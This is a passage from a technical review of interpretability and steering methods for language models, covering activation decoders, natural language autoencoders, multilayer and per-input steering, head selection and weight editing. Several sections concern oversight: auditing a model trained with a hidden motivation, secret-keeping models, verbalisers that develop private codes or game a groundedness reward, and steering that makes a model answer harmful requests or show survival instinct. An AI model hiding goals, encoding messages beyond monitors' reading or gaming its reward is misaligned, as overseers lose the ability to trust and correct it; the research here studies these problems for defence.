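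Using five layers also puts five times as many activations in the prompt (100 instead of 20 for 20 tokens), which can lengthen training. The extra activations make the gain harder to interpret, because Bauer and colleagues found that false statements became rarer, roughly in proportion, as they supplied activations from more tokens. A decoder given one layer at 100 tokens might do as well as one given five layers at 20, but they do not report that comparison. They also found layer 22 by sweeping on the same benchmark they used to report its gain, so some of the 0.025 may be due to luck.

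Reading extra layers helped most when comparing a model before and after further training. For other uses, a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model is a reasonable starting point.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Question-and-answer training requires known correct answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is a general-audience introduction to natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which avoid this requirement by using two models. A verbaliser describes an activation in words, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. A description counts as good if the recovered activation is close to the original.

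Suppose the activation is (2, 1). From the description "a text about Texas", the reconstructor might produce (1.5, 0.5), for a squared error of 0.5. From "a question about the capital of Texas", it might produce (1.9, 1.1), for an error of 0.02. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write the second description.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the reconstructor as a copy cut off after the layer whose activation it reconstructs. The reconstructor receives the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts its last activation into the reconstruction. Training from scratch was unstable, so both models are first trained on Claude's summaries of the text that produced each activation.

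Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation. An automated auditor with an NLA identified the motivation in 12–15% of attempts, without access to the data used to implant it. Without an NLA, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

### Twenty-eight layers in, one layer out

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a natural language autoencoder that reads many layers. Their baseline reads only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, about two thirds of the way up, and they don't report a sweep to choose that layer. The multilayer version gives the verbaliser 28 activations for the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The reconstructor still has to recover only the layer 24 activation.

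One reason to try reading several layers at once was that the baseline sometimes did better with activations from layers it had not trained on. The test used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to keep a secret word that a user has to guess. For six of them (with the words snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), the baseline revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. The multilayer NLA also revealed these six words more reliably than the baseline did from layer 24. But an early layer was already known to help with these six models, so they are the most favourable cases for the multilayer NLA.

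The second test added a vector for one of 58 concepts at layer 12 and checked whether the description mentioned the concept. The multilayer NLA again did better, which is unsurprising because its input included layer 12, where the vector was added, while the baseline received only activations from 12 layers later. The baseline improved when given layer 12 or 18 instead. The result shows that the verbaliser uses the extra layers, but it doesn't show that reading many layers is better than reading one well-chosen layer. The main advantage of reading several layers may be that researchers don't need to know in advance where a signal is strongest.

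On the other evaluations, the multilayer NLA did about as well as the baseline or better. Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser a weighted average of layer-24 activations from earlier tokens, and ended training with a short phase that rewarded accurate statements. The combined version beat the baseline on all but two evaluations.

In one of these evaluations, the question was whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the correct option, then one with the square on a wrong option. If Qwen chose that option, they removed the square and asked again to see whether the answer changed. A judge had to predict whether it would change from a description of the activation at the last square. In the other evaluation, the task was to identify the age group of a blog's author.

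Neither score improved with any change to the recipe, or with training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds. The activations may contain little of this information. Even Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far worse at judging authors' ages from the text than at judging their native language or the period of a book.

Another possibility is that the reward discourages the verbaliser from reporting what it could. The verbaliser gets no reward for mentioning a fact visible only at layer 10 unless that helps to rebuild layer 24. The scores for describing how Qwen solved a maths problem and for dating a book fell after the first 100 rounds, while reconstruction kept improving. Making the reconstructor recover more layers might help, but Bazzani and Mossing tried this in two ways with layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, and neither had a clear benefit.

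### A separate adapter for each layer

The decoders above are all copies of the model they read. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead uses one decoder for many models. A small network called an adapter turns an activation into a series of vectors in the format of the decoder's word vectors, and this series goes in front of the question. In training, the adapter first learns to make the decoder reproduce the text that produced the activation. Then the adapter and a LoRA in the decoder learn together to answer questions about that text.

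The adapters give activations from different models and layers a shared representation, but each combination of model and layer needs its own. The standard adapter has 241.4 million parameters when Llama-3.1-8B supplies the activations and Qwen3-4B decodes them. A set for all 32 layers of Llama would have

32 × 241.4 million ≈ 7.7 billion parameters,

nearly as many as Llama itself. For one layer of a 12-billion-parameter model, a pass through the training data for both stages took 14.3 GPU-hours with a 4-billion-parameter decoder, compared with 33.6 when the model decoded its own activations. Much of the saving comes from storing the activations in advance, so that the larger model needn't stay in memory. A further saving comes from reusing the decoder's LoRA and training only a new adapter, at a small cost in accuracy.

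Choosing the layer still requires a sweep. Among layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33 of Qwen3-4B, the middle-to-late ones gave the best answers. On Llama, this method matched the reference answers about as closely as the single-model decoders did, with average similarity scores of 0.379 for this method, 0.370 for LatentQA and 0.362 for an Activation Oracle. The decoder could in principle take the output of several adapters in one prompt, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* leaves multi-layer reading to future work.

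### Answers that come from the text

Suppose we give a decoder the activation at "Dallas" and ask which state is involved. It might recover the word "Dallas" and then infer "Texas" from facts it learned in training. The answer would be right, but it would not show whether the original model had represented Texas at that layer. This problem, called text inversion, is especially likely because a decoder is itself a language model.

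This explanation could account for some of LatentQA's best results. In one test, Pan and colleagues gave the decoder activations for a phrase that named a country and asked about its currency. The decoder answered correctly 87% of the time, compared with 18% for a linear probe. If the decoder could identify the country, it could itself supply the currency, which a linear probe can't do. The gap therefore doesn't show that the activations contained the currency.

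Adding activations can make the problem worse. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA that reads layer 24 at 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor given those 12 tokens instead of a description recovered 64% of the variation in the activations, against about 80% for the full system. They do not report these measurements for the multilayer version, so it is unclear whether adding layers has a similar effect.

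One way to test for text inversion is to ask the decoder about facts that are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, with details such as a favourite food assigned at random. They recorded activations for "My name is" followed by one of the names, then asked an Activation Oracle about that person. Recovering the text would reveal only the name. The decoders for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without decoder training, and the decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the three open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time. The decoders therefore recovered some information beyond the text, but only a small part of what the models had learned.

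Another method is to decode the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt, which removes much of what the text contributes to both. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* with secret-keeping models and the originals they were made from. The resulting descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

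AObench includes a more direct check, which tests whether the decoder's answers change appropriately when it is given activations for the same words preceded by different text. Bauer and colleagues found a significant improvement on this test. But they once trained a decoder on the full preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well. They don't consider that result reliable. If it held up, decoders could still help establish what a particular activation contains, but for monitoring a model they would offer nothing beyond reading its text.

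There is some evidence that NLA descriptions can add information beyond the text. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B to identify the author's age group, the author's native language or a book's period, using 32 wordings of the questions. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions than when given the text. Descriptions that only repeated the text should not have helped. However, the verbaliser had been trained on summaries by a stronger model, which may have taught it to infer such details from the text.

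### Invented claims

Decoders also make false statements. Karvonen and colleagues found that Activation Oracles often answer when their confidence is low, because they are not trained to express doubt. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, two language models judged 50 answers to factual questions. They rated 64–70% as at least partly right about the topic, but only 24–30% as at least partly right in the details. When one source text described Syria withdrawing and redeploying its forces in Lebanon, the decoder reported Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp.

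NLAs can also produce a good reconstruction from a false description. If the verbaliser writes "wedding" whenever the activation is about Texas, the reconstructor can learn that "wedding" means Texas. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested for such private codes in an artificial setting where the true content was known exactly. Pairs of models trained together consistently developed them. Rewarding the verbaliser for well-founded statements did not solve the problem, because the verbaliser raised its score by changing which sentences counted towards it.

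A description can also identify an activation without explaining it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

The easiest remedy is to sample the decoder several times. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' decoder was right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten samples per question and kept only answers on which at least eight agreed, 19.4% of the questions still had an answer, and 94.3% of those answers were right. For 1,000 questions, that means 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. However, this filter would not catch an error that the decoder makes every time.

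Changes to training can also help. Bauer and colleagues doubled the strength at which the activations enter the decoder, and a combined score for avoiding false statements rose from 79% to 85%. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 compare an NLA's statements with the source text and with likely continuations. Accurate statements were rewarded and false ones penalised. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For an announcement by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the baseline mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised version described an event in a "likely university setting", which is unlikely to be wrong but not very informative. Using the reward only for the last 50 rounds made statements more accurate with little extra vagueness. The only clear drawback was that the descriptions mentioned injected concepts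 less often.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) changes the reconstruction target. A standard reconstructor produces one activation per description, and its expected error is lowest when that activation is the average of all those that fit the description. Suppose one description fits (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both averages are (0, 0) and the expected error is 1 in each case, so both descriptions get the same reward. Flow-NLA, the method the paper proposes, can distinguish them because it models the whole range of activations that fit a description. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, its descriptions remained as useful for predicting behaviour, and unsupported details increased less during training.

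Even with these remedies, no individual statement can be relied on by itself. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

### Steering through the decoder

A decoder can also be used to edit the model it reads. The person doing the editing chooses a question and the answer they want, such as "How will the model speak?" and "Like a pirate". For an activation h, question q and answer a, the decoder's loss is

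L = −log p(a | h, q)

The gradient of L with respect to h shows how to change the activation to make the decoder more likely to give that answer. Pan and colleagues backpropagated this gradient into a LoRA in the original model, rather than applying the change each time the model ran. This edits the model's weights, so the decoder doesn't have to run during use.

One test of steering with the decoder used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype. Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 64.3% of pairs, where 50% would mean no overall preference. Steering the model towards being unbiased reduced this to 60.9%. DPO, a standard method that trains on preferred and rejected texts, did about equally well, reducing it to 61.7%. But DPO needed labelled sentences, while the decoder needed only a description of the goal.

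Pan and colleagues also made larger changes to the model's behaviour. They made it bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to unrelated questions, and its text was more fluent than when they added a steering vector. When they steered it towards malicious personas, it gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests in their test, while the unsteered model gave none. But a method based on steering vectors was better at making text positive, with an average sentiment of 3.19 out of 5 compared with 2.83 for theirs.

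Pan and colleagues regard successful steering as evidence that the decoder reads activations correctly. Successful steering does show that the decoder's answers depend on something in the activations that affects behaviour, but it doesn't rule out text inversion. A change to the activations that makes the decoder infer a pirate's prompt could also make the model talk like a pirate.

They also compared steering through one layer with steering through many. In the first version, the decoder reads only layer 15 and produces one weight update per example. In the second, it reads each layer from 0 to 15 in turn and produces one update per layer for each example. The second version worked better, even though the decoder was trained to read only layer 15. But the second version also makes roughly 15 times as many updates, so the improvement may come from a larger total change to the model rather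 than from using several layers.

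## Editing activations at several layers

Steering several layers at once means choosing which layers to edit, how many, how strongly, and whether to use the same settings for every input. The edit is the same as for one layer, repeated at every layer l in a chosen set:

h_l ← h_l + α_l v_l

Here v_l is the steering vector calculated at layer l, and α_l is its scale. Adding a layer changes where the edit happens and increases its total strength, so the effects of location and strength are hard to separate.

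### Overlap and dose

Suppose we add K vectors of length 1 to the residual stream, all at scale α and with an average cosine of c between pairs, and later layers pass them on unchanged. Their sum has length

α√(K + K(K − 1)c)

Three perpendicular vectors at scale 1 have a sum of length √3 ≈ 1.73. The sum has length √(3 + 6 × 0.65) ≈ 2.63 if the vectors have the average cosine of 0.65 mentioned earlier for the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Steering three of these layers is therefore much like steering one of them 2.6 times as hard.

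Nelwan and Wicaksono compared a scale of 1 with a scale of 1/√K, where K is the number of layers (0.58 for three layers). The smaller scale would keep the total length at 1 if the vectors were perpendicular. When the vectors overlap, the total length still grows as layers are added, but more slowly than with a scale of 1.

| Layers steered | Perpendicular, scale 1 | Cosine 0.65, scale 1 | Cosine 0.65, scale 1/√K |
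|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 4.24 | 1.90 |

Whether an edit helps or harms can depend on its scale. Steering all 32 layers of Llama at scale 1 lowered the probability of the intended answer by 12 to 32 percentage points, depending on the trait. Steering the same layers at a scale of 1/√32 (about 0.18) raised it by 8 to 12 points. On the other model, Aya-Expanse-8B, neither scale had much effect.

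Each extra layer also tends to help less than the one before. When Nelwan and Wicaksono predicted the layers from each prompt, the average probability on Llama rose from 78% to 87% with one layer, 92% with two and 94% with three. Some slowdown is inevitable near 100%. But an extra layer can also make results worse. When Nguyen and colleagues tested LayerNavigator's choices on five models, the average rose from 75.3% without steering to 77.7% with one layer and 79.9% with two, then fell to 78.9% with three.

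One possible reason is that an edit at a low layer changes the activations above it, so vectors calculated on the unsteered model no longer fit. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by adding one layer at a time and recalculating the vectors and layer scores after each addition. This procedure made little difference. With three layers, the average went from 78.9% to 79.2% for LayerNavigator and from 79.4% to 78.8% for the standard version of their own score.

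The number of layers steered can also control the strength of the edit. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), raising the scaling factor changed the model's activations almost at once and then had little further effect, while steering more layers increased the change smoothly.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) tested whether location matters by holding the total steering strength fixed and varying only its division among the layers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a bell-shaped distribution over depth improved honesty more than an even split, a random split, or an even split within a block around the best single layer. This is better evidence that location matters than a comparison of one layer with three. However, two distributions with the same total strength can still produce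 vector sums of different lengths, because some layers' vectors point in more similar directions than others.

Different layers may also need different steering strengths. In *Fusion Steering*, Chang and Yasin (2025) steered every layer of Gemma-2-2B-IT towards its average activations on a text containing the correct answer and an explanation. They tested this on 260 factual questions that the model had answered wrongly. Without steering, 3.5% of the answers passed their combined test of accuracy and quality, compared with 16.2% with one pair of strength settings for all layers and 25.4% with separate settings for the early, middle and late layers. They tuned the settings for each question using the correct answer, so this is oracle selection. Even though the edit used the correct answer, a stricter grader accepted only 13.1% of the responses as fully correct.

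*First-Order Steering* (2026) reports that a method can steer every layer without damaging the output if it calculates the vectors for all layers together. Whether this helps more than steering one layer depends on the model.

### A different layer for each input

*Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) measures how much steering improves when the layer is chosen separately for each input instead of being fixed for all of them. The tests covered 13 behaviours, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions each, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

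Steerability here is how much the log-odds of the intended answer rise when the steering scale increases by 1, estimated from seven scales between −1.5 and 1.5. A steerability of 1.26 means that each one-unit increase in scale multiplies the odds by e^1.26, or about 3.5.

Choosing the best layer for each question, with knowledge of the answer, increased average steerability by 55% on Llama and 86% on Qwen compared with the best fixed layer. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. A method that chooses the layer without knowing the answer may achieve only part of this gain.

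Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt, a vector in which a separate model summarises the prompt's meaning. They tested the predictor with the usual difference-of-means steering vectors and with steering vectors that a network predicts for each input.

| Model and steering vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer |
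|---|---|---|
| Llama, difference of means | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Llama, vector predicted for each input | 2.10 | 2.36 |
| Qwen, difference of means | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| Qwen, vector predicted for each input | 1.89 | 2.07 |

Predicting the layer improved steerability by 10–19%, well short of the oracle's 55% and 86%. In the table, changing the vector at a fixed layer raised steerability on Llama by 67%, while changing the layer and keeping the difference of means raised it by 19%. On Qwen, the figures were 26% and 12%. However, a longer vector also increases steerability, so part of the vector's advantage may come from its length.

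The predictor still beat the fixed layer when Gadgil and colleagues added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The predictor also did better in seven of eight comparisons on open-ended responses. Both methods require sweeping every layer on the training questions, so that step takes the same compute for each.

Steering the top two or three predicted layers gave mixed results. On multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best with difference-of-means vectors, but one layer worked better with vectors predicted for each input. On open-ended responses, two or three layers generally worked better than one. These gains may come from the larger total amount of steering.

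### Several layers for each input

Nelwan and Wicaksono extended this approach to sets of layers. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B towards six traits: conscientiousness, Christian belief, claiming to be conscious, wanting allies, wanting to have an impact on the world, and wanting cognitive enhancement. Each question asks for a yes-or-no response to a statement. For the consciousness trait, the intended answer is yes to "I have some kind of conscious experience" and no to "I lack all conscious experiences".

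Each trait had 700 questions for building the vectors, 200 for training the predictor and 100 for testing. The main comparison covers test questions where the intended answer had a probability below 99% before steering, since the others have almost no room for improvement. That left 58% of the questions for Llama and only 20% for Aya.

The predictor reduces an embedding of the prompt to 25 numbers. A small network turns these into a score for each of the 32 layers, and steering uses the layers with the highest scores. The network learns to predict how steering each layer alone affected the 200 training questions. Training requires the correct answers to those questions, but the predictor doesn't need answers to new ones.

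The table compares the predictor with several alternatives, all steering three layers at scale 1. It gives each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from searching all 4,960 three-layer sets for each question, averaged over the six traits.

| How the three layers are chosen | Uses test answers | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, LayerNavigator | No | 64% | 0% |
| Fixed set, highest average effects on the test questions | Yes | 73% | 63% |
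| Predicted for each question | No | 93% | 65% |
| Best three single layers for each question | Yes | 96% | 84% |
| Best set for another question with the same answer | Yes | 89% | 66% |

The predictor recovered 93% of the oracle's gain on Llama, far more than either fixed set. On Aya it recovered 65%, about as much as the fixed set chosen using the test answers. The Aya estimate is less certain because some traits had as few as eight questions with room for improvement.

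The last row comes from a test that swaps layers between inputs. For each question, Nelwan and Wicaksono used the layers that the exhaustive search had chosen for a different question with the same intended answer. For every trait on both models, the improvement was 1.8 to 9.8 percentage points larger with the question's own layers. They conclude that the best layers depend on the individual input.

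However, borrowed layers could not have beaten a question's own layers in this test, because a question's own layers are by definition the best of all 4,960 sets for that question. The size of the difference is more informative, and borrowed layers did about as well as the predictor on both models.

Much of the predictor's success may therefore come from recognising whether the intended answer is yes or no. This is easy to tell from the statement, and a simple classifier using the same 25 numbers was right at least 89% of the time for every trait. The intended answer also affects which layers work well. For the trait of wanting an impact on the world, layers borrowed from a question with the same answer improved Llama's probability by 30 points, compared with 13 for layers from a question with the opposite answer. The study doesn't include a comparison with two fixed sets of layers, one for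 yes and one for no, which would test whether a finer choice adds anything.

The oracle's advantage also depends on the dose. At scale 1, its average improvement on Llama was 8.4 points larger than that of the fixed set chosen with the test answers. At 1/√K, the difference was 3.5 points. The oracle stayed ahead on average on both models, but much of its advantage at scale 1 came from avoiding damage that a smaller dose would also have avoided.

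### How fixed sets cause harm

The vectors still partly push the model towards the literal word "yes" or "no". A fixed set therefore pushes the answer to every question partly towards the same word, which helps on some questions and hurts on others. The fixed set chosen using the test answers raised the probability of the intended answer by 10 to 19 points on every Llama trait when that answer was "yes", but often lowered it when the intended answer was "no".

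Across all test questions, including those with little room for improvement, steering with this set lowered the average probability of the intended answer for four of the twelve combinations of trait and model. On Llama, the average fell from 81.7% to 73.6% for claims of consciousness, and slightly for wanting allies and wanting an impact. On Aya, it fell from 96.2% to 90.2% for wanting allies. LayerNavigator's sets lowered the average only on Aya, for example from 77.0% to 74.0% for conscientiousness.

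Editing more layers made more right answers wrong. Over 2,400 test cases, the fixed set of three layers chosen using the test answers corrected 223 wrong answers and made 96 right ones wrong. With five layers, it corrected 228 and made 249 wrong. When combined with the stopping rule described below, editing the predicted layers did not lower the average for any trait on either model.

This harm explains much of the predictor's advantage. Across all questions, the predictor was significantly better than the fixed set in 16 of 24 combinations of trait, model and scale. Among questions with room for improvement, it was significantly better in only three and significantly worse in three.

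The fixed set could also be improved, because Nelwan and Wicaksono chose the three layers with the highest individual averages without testing which three work best together. LayerNavigator's set did better on three Llama traits, even though it was chosen without using any answers. A well-chosen fixed set at a suitable dose might therefore narrow the gap further.

For 155 of 206 questions where the model strongly favoured the wrong answer, no method's choice of layers changed the answer. For these, a different vector or strength may matter more than a better choice of layers.

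### When fluent text breaks down

Nelwan and Wicaksono checked whether steering damaged the text by having each steered model explain its answer in 200 tokens. They measured the explanation's perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to another model (here GPT-2 Medium), and counted a rise of more than 100 as severe. They found 942 severe cases in total across all the layer sets they tried.

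Of these, 915 came from one setting, Llama steered towards wanting allies at scale 1. The count in that setting grew from 30 with three layers to 261 with four and 624 with five. No other combination of trait, model and scale had more than 17. The same layer choices that broke Llama's text had almost no effect on Aya's, so these counts are a poor guide to how often other models would fail.

None of the 942 cases occurred at 1/√K. In the worst setting, the fixed set chosen with the test answers raised average perplexity at scale 1 by 160 with three layers and 810 with five. At 1/√K, the increases were only 7 and 9. The breakdown therefore depends mainly on dose, not on the number of layers itself. The final activation did not become longer when the text broke down. Nelwan and Wicaksono suggest that the steering direction crowds out the rest of the activation's content.

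They also developed a stopping rule that chooses the number of layers for each question. It adds the predicted layers one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the probability of the answer that the classifier expects. It stops when another layer raises that probability by less than 0.1 percentage points, or when the model becomes much less likely to answer yes or no at all. It then uses the number of layers that gave the highest probability. For example, if the probability is 60% without steering, 82% with one layer, 91% with two and 90% with three, the rule keeps two layers. The limit is five layers, or three if the model initially favours the other answer.

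The rule used an average of 2.6 layers on Llama and 1.8 on Aya. Among the more aggressive methods, it reduced severe cases from 227 to 1 for the fixed set chosen with the test answers, and from 76 to 1 for greedy selection.

For the predictor, the benefit over always steering three layers was smaller. In a replay of the recorded results, severe cases fell from five to three. The average rise in perplexity on Llama fell from 9.4 to 5.6, while the average improvement in the intended answer fell only from 16.7 to 16.1 points. Most of both changes came from the trait of wanting allies, where the rule limited the damage partly by reducing the intended improvement from 15.9 to 10.6 points.

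A rule that checked the perplexity of the generated text avoided every severe case in the replay and gave a slightly larger improvement. But it requires generating an explanation for every number of layers tried, whereas the standard rule needs only a few short runs. Something like the slower rule may be necessary for open-ended responses, which have no yes-or-no answer to measure.

### Locating heads with a codebook

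The methods described so far edit whole layers. *REAL* can also score individual attention heads, which are often better targets when only part of a layer is responsible for a behaviour. It uses these scores to select heads and to set how strongly to edit each one.

The method trains a separate autoencoder on the activations of each head. In the standard setup, the encoder halves the activation's length, divides the result into eight segments, and replaces each segment with the closest vector from a codebook of 32 learned vectors. The activation becomes a list of eight numbers, such as 5, 17, 17, 2, 30, 8, 1, 24, each identifying a codebook entry. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activation from these entries, and also to group activations from truthful answers together and separate them from activations from untruthful ones.

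Next, two small networks learn how likely each list is, one from truthful answers and one from untruthful answers. The score for a new activation x is

r(x) = log p₊(x) − log p₋(x)

If the list has a probability of 0.004 under the truthful network and 0.001 under the untruthful one, r is log 4, or 1.39. The head's relevance score s is the AUROC of r on validation data, which is the chance that a random truthful answer gets a higher r than a random untruthful one. Steering then uses the highest-scoring heads:

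h ← h + (s / s_max) ε v

where ε is the overall strength and s_max is the highest score of any head. If the best head scores 0.9, a head with a score of 0.6 gets 67% of the full strength. A head at chance, with a score of 0.5, would still get 56% if selected, so the weighting alone does not switch off irrelevant heads.

*REAL* covers eight Llama and Qwen models and nine datasets. The main test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The baseline, inference-time intervention (ITI), ranks heads with linear probes and adds a difference-of-means vector at each selected head. Adding the same type of vector at heads chosen by the codebook method improved scores relative to ITI by 20% on average and 81.5% at most.

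The largest figure is misleading because ITI had made that model much worse. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correct answer was the most likely option for 40.2% of questions without steering, 24.5% with ITI and 44.4% with the new heads. The new heads therefore improved on the unsteered model by 4.2 percentage points, and by an average of 6.7 points across the seven models in this test.

A test on Llama-2-7B-Chat separates the effect of steering location from the effect of steering strength. The table shows accuracy for different numbers of steered heads. Accuracy without steering is 28.5%.

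| Heads steered | ITI's heads | Codebook-selected heads, equal strength | Codebook-selected heads, weighted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 31.4% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 29.1% | 35.6% |
| 1,024 (all) | 17.8% | 17.8% | 31.4% |

The first two columns of results differ only in which heads they include, and they match when both include every head. The 6-point difference at ten heads is therefore good evidence that location matters. At 1,024 heads, every column includes the same heads, so the 14-point gain from weighting must come from the steering strengths. Weighting also lowers the total amount of steering, so reducing every head's strength equally might have produced some of that gain.

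Training the vectors raised scores more than choosing better heads did. LoFiT, which trains a vector for each selected head, reached 59.6% on the same model, compared with 37.0% for differences of means at 48 codebook-selected heads. Codebook selection raised LoFiT's score only to 60.9%. This 1.3-point gain was smaller than the 4.2 points that codebook selection added to ITI, perhaps because training can compensate for an imperfect choice of heads.

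The heads selected for TruthfulQA were also useful on other tests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, they raised accuracy on MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions, from 30.4% with ITI to 36.4%. On CLUTRR, which tests reasoning about family relationships, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 51.3%.

*REAL* also tested the method on whole layers, using questions where the supplied text contradicts what Llama-3-8B has memorised. An existing method, SpARE, steered layers 13 to 16, and codebook scoring added layers 5, 11 and 12. Steering all seven layers with vectors from the same sparse autoencoders improved accuracy over SpARE by 0.6 to 2.5 points across two datasets and both directions of steering. Some of the gain could come from the larger total amount of steering, since SpARE steered only four layers.

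On four behavioural datasets, steering the five highest-scoring layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat worked better than steering the five lowest-scoring. The average probability of answers showing a survival instinct rose from 53.4% to 61.8% with the top five and fell to 49.0% with the bottom five. Layers with higher scores therefore appear to be more useful for steering, but the lowest-scoring layers are a weak baseline.

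Training takes about 50 seconds per head and about three minutes per layer. Training all 1,024 heads one after another takes about 14 hours, but they can be trained in parallel.

### Learning the location and the edit together

A head that separates truthful from untruthful answers well may still be hard to edit. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, avoid a separate scoring step. Their method, JoLA, learns which heads to edit and how to edit them at the same time. For a head's output z, the edit is

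z′ = (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, m rescales the output and a is added to it. The gates g_m and g_a range from 0 to 1. Suppose z = (2, −1), m = (0.5, 0), a = (0, 1), g_m = 0.2 and g_a = 0.9. The first entry becomes 1.1 × 2 = 2.2, and the second becomes −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. If both gates are 0, the head stays unchanged.

Every gate starts open. Training minimises

L = task loss + λ Σ P(gate ≠ 0)

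so each open gate has a cost. If λ is 0.001, keeping one gate open is worthwhile only if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.001. During training, each gate's value is random, with some probability of being exactly 0, which allows the method to learn which gates to close using ordinary gradients. When training ends, each remaining gate is set to its average value.

Lai and colleagues trained JoLA on 200 examples for each of 26 tasks. They compared it with LoRA, with LoFiT, and with ReFT, which learns edits to the activations of chosen layers. The table shows average accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tasks and 14 subject-knowledge tasks.

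| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.7% | 40.0% | 78.7% | 37.2% |
| LoFiT | 56.2% | 27.8% | 69.9% | 43.1% |
| ReFT | 66.0% | 40.9% | 72.7% | 47.7% |
| LoRA | 66.6% | 42.1% | 78.3% | 46.2% |
| JoLA | 70.6% | 47.0% | 82.4% | 51.6% |

JoLA also had the best average scores on the four text-generation tasks. It scored higher than the baselines on two reasoning tasks with 100 to 1,000 examples, and higher than LoRA on six tasks with Llama models of 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter model, most tasks took less than two hours on one A100 processor.

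The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Lai and colleagues averaged each baseline over five settings instead of choosing the best one on validation data. For LoFiT, the settings included different numbers of heads and two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, so a few bad settings could lower its average substantially.

These comparisons also don't separate the effect of where a method edits from how well it edits, since every method learns different parameters. Removing JoLA's gates while still learning the edits tests location more directly, and it made performance worse. Replacing the gates with three existing ways of selecting heads also gave worse results, especially with little data. But closing gates also reduces the number of edits, which could prevent overfitting when there are only 200 examples. Training the same number of edits at randomly chosen heads would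 show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right heads.

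## Editing weights at several layers

A weight edit is permanent, unlike steering, so it suits correcting outdated facts. Most weight-editing methods first find the layers that recall a fact and then rewrite some of those layers' weights, a procedure called locate-then-edit. This approach began in 2022 with ROME, which edits one layer, and MEMIT, which edits several.

### Writing one fact into one layer

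In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing on 1,000 facts to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves them. They corrupted the subject of each sentence, such as "The Space Needle", then restored single components at the subject's last token. Restoring a feed-forward block in the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

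They proposed that these blocks store facts as pairs of keys and values. The first matrix and the nonlinear function turn the subject's activation into a key k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, we need to change W so that the same key gives a different value.

ROME does this in three steps. It puts short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the resulting keys to get k. Gradient descent then finds a target value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats it as a building. The last step updates the matrix:

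W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys.

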